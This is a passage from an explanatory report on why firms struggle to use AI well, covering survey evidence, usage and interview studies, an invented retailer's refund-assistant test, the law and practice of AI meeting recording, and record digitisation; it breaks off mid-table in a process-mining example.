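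The euro-area survey is the most relevant to firms that already use AI and get little from it, because its respondents include occasional and moderate users. Skills were the obstacle they named most often, but three-quarters of firms named something else. Missing organisational context barely appears in any of the surveys' lists of obstacles. The nearest item is Eurostat's lack of necessary data, which 6.5 per cent of medium-sized firms named, against 10.5 per cent for lack of expertise. The surveys therefore give more support to the claim that firms lack people who can build with AI than to the claim that they lack records. They may understate missing context, however, because a manager who has never tried an AI assistant on refunds can't know that it would need to be told about promises made on the phone.

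Companies that sell data software also run surveys of this kind, which tend to find a "data problem". Even an honest seller can get this result, because it often questions its own customers and contacts, many of whom manage data for a living and notice the data side of any difficulty. The seller also writes the list of answers. If the list includes poor data quality, scattered data and unclear data ownership but omits "we have no use for AI", data will come first whatever the respondents think. Hardly any manager would deny having some trouble with data, and a seller has little reason to publish a survey that makes its product look irrelevant.

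The wording of a neutral survey can also make data look like a bigger obstacle than it is. The euro-area survey groups data, privacy and ethics in one category, which ranked joint second among obstacles, but some of the firms that chose it were probably thinking of privacy law. Eurostat listed missing data separately, and it ranked fourth among medium-sized firms.

### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

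Firms that report an obstacle are often further ahead with AI than those that don't. Among euro-area firms, those backed by venture capital are among the most advanced users of AI, yet they named skills as an obstacle most often, at 39 per cent, and 31 per cent of them named incompatible systems. Denmark and Finland are near the top of Europe's adoption rankings, and their medium-sized firms are also among the most likely to say they lack expertise (15.4 and 14.0 per cent). Part of the reason must be that more firms there have considered AI. But if a lack of expertise simply kept firms from using AI, the firms that name it should tend to use AI less. It seems more likely that firms discover the shortage when they attempt something ambitious.

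A manager can also correctly report an obstacle that isn't causing the problem. The invented retailer has no engineer who can build with AI, so its manager would be right to tick "lack of expertise". But if the retailer hired one, the assistant would still turn down the customer with the boots, because nobody wrote down her colleague's promise. In the North Carolina figures, only 1 per cent of the businesses that used AI had hired new staff for it, 16 per cent had trained existing staff, and 63 per cent had changed nothing in how they operate. A shortage of specialists evidently doesn't prevent light use, though it may hinder more demanding projects.

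The reasons firms give for adopting AI have not been a reliable guide either. TechInformed describes a July 2026 paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared early adopters' reasons for using AI with what later happened in their industries, and found that the two did not consistently match. The paper doesn't directly test firms' reasons for avoiding AI, but there is no obvious reason to trust those more.

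### What usage data show

Usage records show what firms do with AI, regardless of what they would report in a survey. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), who work at Anthropic, analysed one million exchanges from August 2025 in which customers' own software sent Claude a request and received a reply. They used Claude to match the exchanges with tasks from O*NET, a US catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. For each task, they then calculated the average length of the output and of the input, which includes instructions, files and data.

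Tasks with 1 per cent longer inputs had outputs about 0.38 per cent longer. A task with twice as much input as another has about 30 per cent more output (2^0.38 ≈ 1.30), and one with ten times as much has about 2.4 times the output.

Appel and colleagues infer that access to information may limit complex uses of AI more than the models' abilities do. They argue that customers pay for input and so have a reason to send only what the task requires. The input's length therefore indicates how much context the task needs. Longer outputs tend to come from more complex work. Since inputs vary by a greater proportion than outputs, complex work seems to need disproportionately more context, and a firm that can't gather this context can't hand over the work. A programmer who wants Claude to reorganise part of a large program can give it the code, which is already in one place. But a manager who wants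 a sales strategy for an important client would need to supply the customer database and the unwritten knowledge of account executives, marketers and outside contacts.

The idea is reasonable and fits the fact that 44 per cent of this traffic consisted of computing and mathematical tasks, mostly software, where the context is already digital. But that share could also be high because models are strong at software, programmers can test the results within minutes, and programmers are the people best placed to connect Claude to other software.

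The figure of 0.38 does little to distinguish between these explanations, because output length is a poor measure of complexity or value. In the researchers' own ranking, responding to customer complaints is among the tasks with the shortest outputs, and Claude, asked to summarise that group, described it as simple, routine work. The boots request belongs in that group. The right reply is two lines long, but writing it takes everything a good clerk knows about the case. Many tasks like this, which need a lot of context but produce short outputs, would flatten the relationship even if every firm had all the context it wanted.

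The data are also correlations between different tasks, not the results of adding context to one task and seeing whether the output improved. Nor does the slope alone establish that long outputs need disproportionately long inputs. If input and output lengths are only loosely related, output can rise slowly with input while input also rises slowly with output. Similarly, tall fathers tend to have sons who are tall by a smaller margin, and the same is true of tall sons and their fathers.

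Another result from the same study casts some doubt on the assumption that customers trim their inputs to save money. After allowing for differences between kinds of task, Appel and colleagues found that a 1 per cent higher cost went with only 0.29 per cent less use. Customers who care so little about price may well paste in a whole manual when two pages would do. The study also can't count the tasks that would matter most, those that firms gave up on for lack of context, because they never appear in the records.

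Appel and colleagues acknowledge another possible cause, context rot on long inputs. That would be a weakness of the models, and newer ones may have less of it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it earns more when customers send its models more text.

### What engineers report

Interviews can reveal cases that usage records miss, such as a system a firm built but did not dare to use. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software development. They placed each company on a scale from 0, where staff use AI on their own initiative, to 5, where agents monitor and repair software by themselves. Seven companies were at level 1, where the employer provides AI assistants. Four were at level 2, where agents carry out limited tasks such as reviewing code. One was at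 level 3, where several agents pass parts of a job to one another under human direction.

Four of the 12 had experimental systems that went beyond what they used in daily work. Since these systems already existed, a lack of interest can't explain why the companies kept them out of production. The interviewees described four difficulties:

- Information was scattered across code, documents, requirements and regulations, and there was more of it than an agent could take in at once.
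- Models did badly on the company's own material, such as private programming languages, internal definitions and special hardware.
- Outputs varied from run to run, and tests could not establish that a result did what the engineers intended.
- Confidentiality rules kept some information on the company's premises, often forcing it to use smaller and weaker models there.

Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues reduce these to two underlying problems. The first is missing information, including the scattered records and the private material, which confidentiality makes worse. An engineer at a company that avoided AI for the code inside its devices thought it unfair to compare agents with developers, because "the agents do not have all the information". The second problem is the lack of any way to confirm, on a large scale, that an output is right. A company in a safety-regulated industry had built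 agents that broke down possible malfunctions, rated their severity and drew up a table of requirements. It could not rely on them for safety work because that work requires a documented account of how a tool can fail, which a system whose answers vary cannot provide.

The explanation that firms lack context, records and people leaves out this second problem. More context does not solve it. The one company at level 3 kept its work on a single cloud platform and had few old systems, so its agents could reach information more easily, but people still had to judge whether the outputs made sense. Every level 2 company had a person verify results, and one required two reviewers for each piece of code. Such checking gets harder to sustain as agents produce more. For some difficult tasks, two engineers at level 1 companies found it faster to write the code themselves than to check and fix the AI's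 code.

Better access to information did help in some cases. At another company, agents that used internal documentation to review code reportedly cut the time to fix a bug from days or weeks to hours. But staff then had to keep updating the documentation as the code changed, which was considerable work.

The study covered 16 people recruited through professional networks, so it can't show how common either problem is, and it relies on their own accounts. It also concerns software, where programs and tests catch at least some mistakes automatically. Refund decisions have no equivalent check, so the retailer may find it harder than these companies to confirm that an answer is right, even though the decision itself is simpler.

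The obstacles interact, which makes them hard to rank. Appel and colleagues mention the "O-ring" idea from economics, under which a single weak part can spoil the whole product. If a task needs a capable model, internal data and regulatory approval, it can't go ahead without all three. A firm that removes one of two obstacles may see no improvement and mistakenly conclude that it removed the wrong one. A confidentiality rule can also turn a context problem into a model problem, as it did for the companies that had to run weaker models on their own premises.

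### A test a firm can run

A firm can learn more about its own case by checking whether each of the AI's mistakes is fixed by supplying missing facts or by using a stronger model.

Suppose the invented retailer draws 100 requests at random from last month's 2,000. Two experienced clerks decide each one separately, before seeing the assistant's answers. Where they disagree, the team leader settles the matter from the policy or past practice. In seven cases neither provides an answer, and the staff can't agree. The assistant then handles all 100 using the records as they stood on the day each request came in, because today's order records show which refunds the shop paid and would reveal the answers.

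The assistant gets 62 right. The other 38 include the seven without an agreed answer, since no reply to those can be marked correct. A clerk goes through the 38 and adds whatever facts the assistant lacked. She includes only facts that somebody in the firm knew at the time ("Tom promised her two extra weeks on 3 March") and leaves out the conclusion, because otherwise the test would only measure whether the assistant can follow an order. With those facts, the assistant gets 27 of the 38 right. The retailer then gives the remaining 11 to a stronger model, with the same facts, and it gets four right. The last seven are the ones on which the staff disagree.

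| Result of the test | Requests in 100 | Requests a month | Clerks' time a month | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right from the start | 62 | 1,240 | 248 hours | Spot checks |
| Right once the clerk adds facts | 27 | 540 | 108 hours | Records, connections and written rules |
| Right with those facts and a stronger model | 4 | 80 | 16 hours | A better model, or a clerk |
| No agreed answer | 7 | 140 | 28 hours | A decision by management |

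Missing context is by far the biggest obstacle for this retailer, but different missing facts need different fixes, so the clerk should also note where each fact came from. Suppose that 11 of the 27 requests needed only the order database, which nobody had connected. Nine needed something a colleague had said on the phone, five needed the clerks' unwritten leeway for old customers, and two needed the name of the person who really approves refunds. Connecting the database would take an engineer a few days. Capturing phone promises would require recording calls, or at least a habit of noting promises in the order record. Someone could write down the leeway in an afternoon, once the clerks agree on what it is, and correct the approver's name in the handbook in five minutes. Where a request lacks several facts, it makes sense to count it under the one that is hardest to supply, because the request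 will keep failing until the firm supplies that fact.

None of these groups is called "lack of expertise", the top reason in the euro-area survey. A shortage of skilled people shows up instead in how long easy problems, such as the unconnected database, go unfixed. Lack of expertise is probably the retailer's problem if the 11 database cases are still failing in the summer, but not if it can fix them within a week of seeing the result.

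The four requests that needed a stronger model justify less effort. They account for 16 hours of clerks' work a month, so the retailer can compare the extra price of the model with the cost of those hours, or leave such requests to a clerk. Because models are improving quickly, it can also wait and rerun the same 100 requests when a new one comes out. If confidentiality rules required the retailer to use a small model on its own computers, this group would probably be larger.

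The order of the steps affects the count. The retailer added the missing facts first, so the 27 requests this fixed may include some that a stronger model would also have fixed. To find them, it should run the stronger model on the 38 failures without the clerk's additions. If this fixes five of the 27, the retailer can choose the cheaper fix for those five, and the other 22 depend on the missing facts alone. It should also rerun the 38 with nothing changed, since a model may answer the same request differently on another day. If two of them succeed, luck probably accounts for about two of the clerk's successes as well.

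A sample of 100 is large enough to identify the biggest group but not to rank the small ones. If 27 of 100 random requests fail because facts were missing, the true share among all requests probably lies between 19 and 36 per cent. For the four that needed a stronger model, the range is roughly 2 to 10 per cent, and for the seven without an agreed answer it is 3 to 14 per cent, so the retailer can't tell which of these two groups is larger. The test also covers only the quality of the answers, so a right answer that waits two days for a team leader's approval still counts as right.

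The firm has yet to decide what the right answer is for the last seven requests, so no model or record can put them right. One clerk accepts boots that a customer has worn outdoors once, another refuses them, and the policy's only guidance is "light wear". In the engineers' interviews, by contrast, the right answer usually existed but only a person could recognise it. The team leader could settle how to treat worn boots by ruling on a dozen photographs of returned pairs, or could decide that such cases should always go to a person. Until then, a customer's refund depends on which clerk opens her email, and an assistant that learned from past decisions would pick up both clerks' habits.

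## Recording meetings and conversations

In the invented retailer's test, the assistant failed on nine of the 100 refund requests because it had no record of what a colleague had said on the phone. At that rate it would fail on 180 requests a month, which take the clerks 36 hours. Recording the calls would give it that information, and the same software can record a firm's internal meetings.

Databases tend to record the outcome of a discussion but not the reasons for it. In Techzine's *Bluedot co-founder*, Dima Eremin of the meeting transcription company Bluedot gives the example of a sales system that records the loss of a customer, while only the conversation shows that the customer rejected the timetable. Verma (2026), in *Google Meet exec on the knowledge engine hiding in your calendar*, says that teams repeat old debates because they forget how they reached decisions. Both men sell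 software that records meetings, but most people who have worked in an office will recognise the problem.

The reason for a rule matters most in cases that the people who wrote it did not foresee. Suppose the retailer's managers set the 30-day limit because their supplier takes boots back for only 45 days, but the written policy states only the limit. An assistant that knew the reason could work out that a return after 41 days costs the shop little, while a return after 50 days costs it the price of the boots.

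### The case for recording by default

*Everything is Recorded Now* (Haber, 2026) makes the boldest case for recording. Haber, who works at the venture capital firm a16z, argues that companies should introduce AI to the business as they would a new employee, who learns more from sitting in on meetings than from reading the company wiki. People handle exceptions and set expectations in meetings, and an AI system can attend all of them. He believes a model that has taken in two years of internal discussion makes a better assistant than one that has read only the documents. Executives could also have their AI sit in on meetings they miss and tell them what matters.

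Haber cites as precedents Bridgewater, a hedge fund that recorded everything as a matter of policy, and OpenAI, which he says now records essentially everything and has agents stand in for absent senior leaders. He gives no source for his account of OpenAI and no evidence that either firm made better decisions as a result. Bridgewater shows that a firm can work this way, but it adopted the policy long before AI could make much use of the recordings. Haber's main evidence is his own experience with Granola, a note-taking app that he says understands a16z better than almost any other tool he uses.

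Haber also has an interest in the outcome, because venture capital firms profit when the companies they back grow, and he describes software built on recorded conversation as a large opportunity for investors. He concedes that companies with a strong writing culture, such as Stripe and Anthropic, already capture most of their context. Firms that write down their decisions and reasons therefore have less to gain from recording.

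In June 2026 Haber bet that recording would be far less contested within six months. Since then, plaintiffs have sued Granola, and a court in California has allowed the main claims against its rival Otter to go ahead.

### From a conversation to a usable record

A firm that wants to use its conversations has to decide which ones to record, get consent and transcribe them. It then has to extract the decisions, have someone confirm them, control who can see the records and delete them on time.

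A firm that records everything will capture material it should not keep in a searchable store. *AI Notetakers*, a guide from the law firm Mayer Brown, singles out interviews in workplace investigations and discussions of an employee's disability, which may contain medical information that US employers must file separately. If staff choose for themselves which meetings to record, the firm may lack the conversations that would help it in a dispute. It is safer to set a rule for each kind of meeting. Eremin advises starting with one failure of memory, such as poor handovers between account managers. The retailer has already identified one through its test, so it should begin with customer calls about orders.

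Getting consent means telling people before the recording starts, telling those who join late, and knowing what to do if somebody objects. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* (2026) suggests a line in the calendar invitation, a spoken script and a roll call. Silence is weak evidence of consent because people may go along with a recording rather than disrupt the meeting, especially at work, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green points out. A notice can also be too vague. Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, describe a woman who called a Chipotle restaurant and reached a voice system run by an AI company, SoundHound. She heard that the call would be recorded, but she alleges in her lawsuit that nobody told her an outside company would receive the conversation and use it to improve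 its models. The familiar message that "calls may be recorded" doesn't tell callers this either.

Software then turns the speech into text and attributes each sentence to a speaker. Mayer Brown warns that it may make more mistakes with accents it has been exposed to less often, so the record may be least accurate for particular groups of staff or customers. Attributing a sentence to the wrong person can do more damage than mishearing a word. For example, if the software confuses the customer with the boots and Tom, the colleague on the phone, it could record her claim that she has two more weeks as a promise from him, or his promise as her claim.

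A full transcript is poor material for an assistant because people think aloud, so the next step is to extract the decisions, each with an owner and a date. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes how this can fail, using a test by Fox and colleagues of three commercial AI scribes, which are programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. In one mock consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb splint and a moment later chose a wrist brace instead. One scribe's note recorded the splint as applied. This was one error by one product, but people often revise suggestions aloud in meetings.

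For the boots, a good record of the phone call might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Return deadline moved from 7 to 21 March |
| Applies to | This order only |
| Reason | Her size was out of stock and she was waiting for an exchange |
| Decided by | Tom, customer service |
| Date | 3 March |
| Replaces | The standard 30-day limit, for this order |
| Confirmed | By Tom, 3 March |
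| Source | The call recording, fourth minute |

"Applies to" keeps the assistant from treating a favour to one customer as a rule for everyone. "Replaces" covers decisions that somebody later changes. Suppose her size came back into stock on 10 March, and another colleague rang her and agreed that 14 March would be the last day for an exchange or refund. A search would find both dates, with nothing in the wording to show which one holds. If the later record names the one it replaces, software can mark the earlier one as out of date. Where the records don't show which version holds, Eremin argues that a system should show the conflict instead of letting the model quietly pick one.

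The person who made the decision should confirm the record, preferably on the same day. SmarterArticles says an AI scribe's mistakes are written well enough that a tired reader can miss them. Checking also takes time. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, a study of 17 family doctors, found that the doctors spent significant time editing the scribes' output.

Checking the software's flags looks worthwhile for the retailer. Suppose it flags 300 possible promises a month, including many false alarms, and staff need a minute to accept or reject each one, or five hours in total. If the confirmed records let the assistant settle nine in ten of the 180 requests, the clerks save about 32 hours, for a net saving of 27. But staff could instead type a line into the order record whenever they made a promise. At half a minute each, that would take an hour and a half, less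 than checking the flags, as long as they kept doing it.

Access rights determine who can see recordings and transcripts. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) describes the case of Lindsay Waninger, a scientist whom Marathon Engineering dismissed in a remote meeting in February 2025. Fireflies, an AI notetaker, recorded the meeting and automatically sent her a transcript that included what her colleagues said after she left the call. One of them hoped that her replacement would be a "relatively strapping young man". She sued for sex discrimination in August 2026. Automatic sharing can cause this problem even when the transcript is accurate, and Clifford Chance recommends turning it off. Eremin would go further and keep separate stores for sales, product, legal and personnel matters, each with its own permissions. The refund assistant, for instance, needs the confirmed promise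 but not the audio of the call.

Finally, every recording needs a deletion date. Firms that delete on a schedule must be able to stop, because they have to preserve evidence once a lawsuit is under way. Epstein Becker Green warns that automatic settings can lead a firm to keep too many transcripts or to destroy ones it should have kept. The retailer might delete the audio after 90 days and keep the confirmed promise for as long as it keeps the order. The refund assistant would still have the information it needs, but the retailer would lose the full conversations, which have a different use.

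### Learning from customer conversations

Full conversations can serve as training examples of how good staff handle customers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied an early case at a large US company that sells business software. Its support staff, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small businesses by text chat.

A supplier had trained a version of OpenAI's GPT on the company's past support conversations, each labelled with whether the worker had solved the problem, how long it took, and whether the worker was one of the company's top performers. During a live chat, the assistant suggested replies and links to internal documents, which the worker could use, edit or ignore.

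Brynjolfsson and colleagues had data on 5,172 workers, of whom 1,636 received the assistant, mostly in autumn and winter 2020–21. Because the supplier could train only a few people at a time, members of the same team started on different dates. The researchers could therefore compare how workers' results changed after they received the assistant with how results changed over the same period among workers without it. Managers chose the order, so the rollout was not randomised, but 22 workers who had received the assistant in an earlier randomised pilot improved by similar amounts.

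Workers with the assistant solved 15 per cent more problems an hour, an increase of about 0.3 from an average of just under two. The gain was about 30 per cent for less skilled and less experienced workers, and 36 per cent for the least skilled fifth. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience without it. The most skilled fifth did not become more productive, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

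Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the assistant probably passed on the habits of the best workers. Low-skilled workers' messages became more like those of high-skilled workers, and workers who had used the assistant kept some of their gains when a software failure made it unavailable. If this is right, the saved conversations gave the model the examples it needed to learn some of the best workers' tacit knowledge.

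However, the study compared workers who had this assistant with workers who had none. It did not test a general model that had never seen the company's conversations, so its results don't show how much of the effect came from the recordings and how much any capable model would have produced. The study also predates ChatGPT, and today's general models write polite, well-organised replies without such training.

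A newer experiment involved work much closer to the retailer's. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, analysed a four-week trial in early 2024 at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, which randomly gave an AI assistant to about half of 5,940 fairly new support workers. The workers handled refunds, returns, exchanges and similar problems by chat. The assistant, which the company had trained on earlier chats and order details, suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it.

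Workers with access to the assistant identified problems 7.9 per cent faster, but whole chats became only 1.1 per cent shorter, about five seconds on an average of nearly eight minutes. Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days, about 38 per cent, did not change. Workers used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats, and Ni and colleagues estimate that the effects of using them were about four times as large. Among the best-rated fifth of workers, ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem. These workers took longer to return to each chat, which suggests that the assistant disrupted how they handled several customers at once.

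The software company's 15 per cent would save the invented retailer about 52 of its 400 hours of refund work a month, and the Alibaba figure would save about four. Part of the difference is probably that technical support chats lasted about 40 minutes, with much of that time spent on diagnosis, while refunds follow standard procedures. Even without the assistant, Alibaba's workers could see each customer's order history and search a library of standard replies, so they had much of the useful context before the trial began.

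Neither assistant would have solved the problem of the boots, because a model trained on past conversations can learn how clerks usually treat a long-standing customer who is late, but not what Tom promised this customer. To find that out, software has to extract the specific fact from the specific conversation, as medical scribes do.

### AI note-taking in medical consultations

Researchers have tested AI note-taking more rigorously with doctors than with office workers. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to one of two AI scribes or to their usual way of working for two months. Compared with the control group, physicians using Nabla cut their note-writing time by 9.5 per cent (plausible range 2 to 17 per cent), while those using Microsoft's DAX Copilot cut it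 by 1.7 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. Physicians used the scribes in about a third of visits or fewer, which would dilute any effect. They also reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally" with both.

Scribes may do more for doctors' wellbeing than for their speed. A trial at the University of Wisconsin gave 66 clinicians access in three randomly assigned waves over 24 weeks. *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (Rethinking Clinical Trials, 2026) reports that burnout fell by 20 per cent and that clinicians spent less time on notes and after-hours work. The software company did not fund the trial, according to slides from a talk on it, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026). The Los Angeles trial also found signs of less burnout, though its researchers want larger trials to confirm them.

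The time saved hasn't clearly led to more patients seen. Mass General Research Institute's *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden* summarises a review of more than 198,000 emergency visits. AI scribes saved physicians 1.6 minutes a note and human scribes 3.3 minutes, but neither raised clinical work done per hour. Physicians were not randomly assigned, so these figures are less certain than those from the trials. Europa Press' *La IA ahorra tiempo a los médicos al redactar informes* (2026) describes a study in which doctors who had signed up for an AI transcription programme also saved time without becoming more productive.

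These results only partly apply to ordinary meetings. A doctor has to write a note after every visit, so a scribe takes over existing work. Most meetings produce no formal record, so recording them adds the work of checking a summary without removing any other work. A consultation also usually has two main speakers, a standard form of note and a professional who is responsible for its accuracy. In a planning meeting of eight people, everybody may assume that somebody else has checked the summary.

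The customer-service results carry over to similar work, such as sales calls and complaints, where a firm has thousands of similar conversations and knows how each one ended. A management meeting has no such recorded outcome, and its topic may never come up again. Haber claims that access to a firm's internal discussions improves an assistant's work, but none of these studies tested this. For the retailer, the evidence gives more reason to record customer calls than to record the managers' weekly meeting.

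### Consent and wiretapping law

US federal law generally allows a recording if one participant consents. About a dozen states, including California, Florida, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Washington, require everyone's consent, though Mayer Brown lists twelve and Bloomberg Government nine. Participants in a remote meeting may be anywhere, and California has applied its rule to people recording from other states. Mayer Brown and Bloomberg Government both recommend following the strictest rule and asking everyone for consent.

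Asking everybody for permission may still not be enough if the software company keeps the conversation for its own purposes. In a lawsuit against Otter, meeting participants without Otter accounts allege that its notetaker recorded them without their consent and that the company used the recordings to train its models. Otter argues that it only provides a service to the account holder, as a tape recorder would. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the court let the central claims proceed in August 2026 because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter used the conversations commercially. Mealey's' *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) notes that the judge dismissed other claims, including one of unauthorised computer access. Clifford Chance overstates the ruling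 when it says the court held that Otter was an eavesdropper, because the court decided only whether the case could continue.

The suit against Granola challenges a feature that the company advertises. The app captures sound on the user's own computer instead of sending a visible bot into the meeting, so other people may not know it is there. Granola offers notices, but the customer has to turn them on. Federal law normally requires only one party's consent, in this case the customer's, unless the customer records in order to commit a crime or another legal wrong. The plaintiffs argue that breaking California's law is such a wrong. If courts accept this, the one-party rule will protect far fewer recordings.

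In the Fireflies case in Illinois, Katelin Cruz alleges that the software's speaker identification feature made a voiceprint of her during a non-profit group's online meeting. A voiceprint is a digital profile that can identify a person by voice. Illinois requires written consent to make one, and a published schedule for destroying voiceprints no later than three years after the last contact. A firm can reduce the risk by turning the feature off and labelling speakers by phone line or login, though this can't distinguish people who share a microphone.

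Courts have dismissed some of these suits. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that in January a federal court in Illinois dismissed a wiretapping claim against the call platform RingCentral and its customer Heartland Dental. In July another court dismissed a suit over the Gemini assistant in Google's email and meeting products because the plaintiffs had not shown concrete harm, although Bleicher and Landis note that the plaintiffs have since amended it. Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies* noted that no court had ruled on the merits of the Otter, Granola or Fireflies suits, and the August decision on Otter did not change that.

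The uncertainty affects customers as well as suppliers, because a firm may share liability with a supplier that reserves the right to mine the firm's data. For now, the best protection is a contract that bars the supplier from using the conversations for its own purposes. This removes the fact that decided the Otter ruling, though some Californian courts object to a supplier that is able to use the data even if it doesn't.

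### Transcripts in court and frankness in meetings

Lawyers worry about meeting transcripts because an opponent in a lawsuit can demand them. Unlike minutes, which summarise a discussion, a transcript includes every joke, guess and retracted remark. PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026), citing The New York Times, reported in June that company lawyers had begun removing AI notetakers before meetings start.

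Haber replies that professionals already accept this risk in emails and chat messages, which courts can also obtain. This is partly right, but people can reread an email before they send it. A recording can also help a firm, for example by settling the matter when a customer wrongly insists that Tom promised her three months. Transcripts are not always reliable evidence. In 2024 a federal court in South Carolina declined to consider automatic transcripts because they contained errors.

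Recording legal advice poses a particular problem because clients can lose confidentiality if an outsider has access to what they tell a lawyer. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cahill Discusses A.I. Note Takers in Corporate Meetings* reports that courts have not directly decided whether an AI notetaker counts as an outsider. In February 2026 a New York judge refused to protect material that a defendant had produced on his own with Claude, while a Michigan judge refused to make a self-represented litigant hand over ChatGPT records. Both cases concerned typed exchanges with a chatbot, so it is unclear whether the rulings would apply to meetings.

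The New York City Bar Association's formal opinion of December 2025 gives lawyers firmer instructions. They must tell clients about any AI recording and get their consent, consider whether recording is in the client's interest, and check a transcript or summary before keeping it, since somebody may rely on it years later. The opinion governs lawyers' conduct with clients, not business meetings in general, but its advice to ask first whether a recording is wise would suit most firms better than recording by default.

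People may also speak less freely when they are recorded. 2Civility, a site for lawyers in Illinois, argues that lawyers who are being recorded will be slower to think aloud or admit weaknesses in a case, and that clients may withhold sensitive details. Mayer Brown expects the same of witnesses in workplace investigations. These are predictions, but the family doctors in the study of scribes did change how they spoke, phrasing some remarks for the software as well as the patient.

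If people save the frank part of a discussion for the corridor, the recording will contain the decision and a tidy version of the reasons, and an assistant will treat that version as complete. Exempting sensitive meetings helps, but Haber concedes that people will abuse the exemptions. This is less of a problem for the retailer's customer calls, since Tom has no reason to hide a promise he wants the shop to keep.

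## Digitising processes and records

Recorded calls would show the invented retailer's assistant what staff promise on the phone. Clerks also rely on paper slips, several databases and ways of working that nobody has written down. Digitising these means turning paper and scans into usable text, connecting records held in different systems, and recording how people do the work. A firm can finish one of these jobs without having done the others. Many offices, for example, have no paper left, but their managers couldn't say how staff handle a late return.

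### Turning paper into usable text

Warehouse staff at the retailer inspect each returned item and note its condition on a slip, for example "scuffed left heel, no box". To make the slips usable, somebody scans them and software recognises the characters. A language model that accepts images can then pick out the order number, the date and the remark. A person checks the doubtful readings, and the software files each result and its image with the order, so a clerk can look at the original.

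If the software reads 99.5 per cent of characters correctly and its mistakes are random, it will get a ten-digit order number right about 95 per cent of the time (0.995^10 ≈ 0.951). Out of 1,000 slips a month, it would misread the number on about 50, and the assistant might assess one customer's boots from the description of another's. Software can catch most of these errors by looking up the number and checking that the order includes the item on the slip. The remark about the heel is harder to check, because many wrong readings would be just as plausible.

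Software may also misread a document's layout, running the columns of a table together or missing handwritten notes in the margin, where staff often record exceptions. Old documents are a worse problem for an assistant, because a clean scan of the 2019 returns policy looks as authoritative as the current one. Each document therefore needs a date and a label showing whether it still applies.

The retailer also has to choose how far back to scan its slips. Few refund requests concern orders more than a few months old, so scanning ten years of slips would help the assistant very little. The retailer may do better to replace the slip with a phone form that records the order's barcode, a photograph and a comment. That would end most of the scanning and give the team leader example photographs for deciding what counts as light wear.

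### Connecting separate systems

In the retailer's test, 11 requests in 100 failed only because the assistant had no access to the order database. At that rate, the missing connection affects 220 requests and 44 hours of clerks' time a month. An engineer would start by listing the facts a refund depends on, the system that holds each one, and the identifier that system uses.

| Fact | System | Identifier |
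|---|---|---|
| Price and delivery date | Order database | Order number |
| Condition of the returned item | Warehouse system | Parcel number |
| What the customer has written | Support mailbox | Email address |
| Whether the shop has already paid | Payment company's records | Transaction number |

No identifier appears in all four systems, so the engineer has to match records between them. The order database probably stores the parcel and transaction numbers, so three of the four can be linked that way. Email addresses are less reliable. The customer with the boots may have ordered from a work address since 2017 and complained from a private one. The assistant would then treat her as a new customer and refuse her the usual leeway. Matching on name and postcode could merge the records of a mother and daughter who share both.

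The next choice is whether to copy the records into one store or let the assistant query each system live. A copy is quick to search and works even with old systems that other software can't query, but it goes out of date. If the copy refreshes overnight, a refund that a clerk pays at ten still looks unpaid at noon, and the assistant may pay it again. The retailer could query payments live and use a copy for purchase history. It should also start by giving the assistant read-only access, because an assistant that can issue refunds can lose money by acting on a wrong answer.

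Connections also break without anybody noticing. If a supplier renames a field in a software update, the assistant may receive a blank and read it as "no earlier purchases". Each connection needs an owner who is alerted when the number of blanks jumps. Factories face similar problems on a larger scale. *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (Lee, Su and colleagues, 2026) calls data quality one of the most critical challenges, because industrial data are often noisy, incomplete or in inconsistent formats. It also lists the difficulty of integrating systems as an obstacle to using AI in real production.

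### Finding the process in an event log

Process mining means reconstructing how work is really done from event logs. An event log is a table of recorded steps, each with a case number, an activity and a time. Much business software already keeps something close to one, because it stamps each change to a record with the time. Suppose the retailer exports the log for ten refund requests. These are the rows for three of them:

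| Case | Activity | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive | 2 March, 09:05 |
| 1 | Check | 2 March, 10:20 |
| 1 | Approve | 2 March, 10:31 |
| 1 | Pay | 2 March, 10:33 |
| 7 | Receive | 2 March, 09:40 |
| 7 | Check | 2 March, 11:02 |
| 7 | Ask manager | 2 March, 11:10 |
| 7 | Approve | 4 March, 09:15 |
| 7 | Pay | 4 March, 09:20 |
| 10 | Receive | 3 March, 14:00 |
| 10 | Approve | 3 March, 14:02 |
| 10 | Pay | 3 March, 14:03 |

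The full log has 42 rows. Sorting them by case and then by time shows that the ten requests took three paths:

- Six went receive, check, approve, pay.
- Three went receive, check, ask manager, approve, pay.
- One went receive, approve, pay, with no check.

The software then counts how often one step comes directly after another in the same case. Ten cases with 42 rows in total give 32 such pairs.

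| Step | Next step | Count | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive | Check | 9 | 0.90 |
| Receive | Approve | 1 | 0.50 |
| Check | Approve | 6 | 0.86 |
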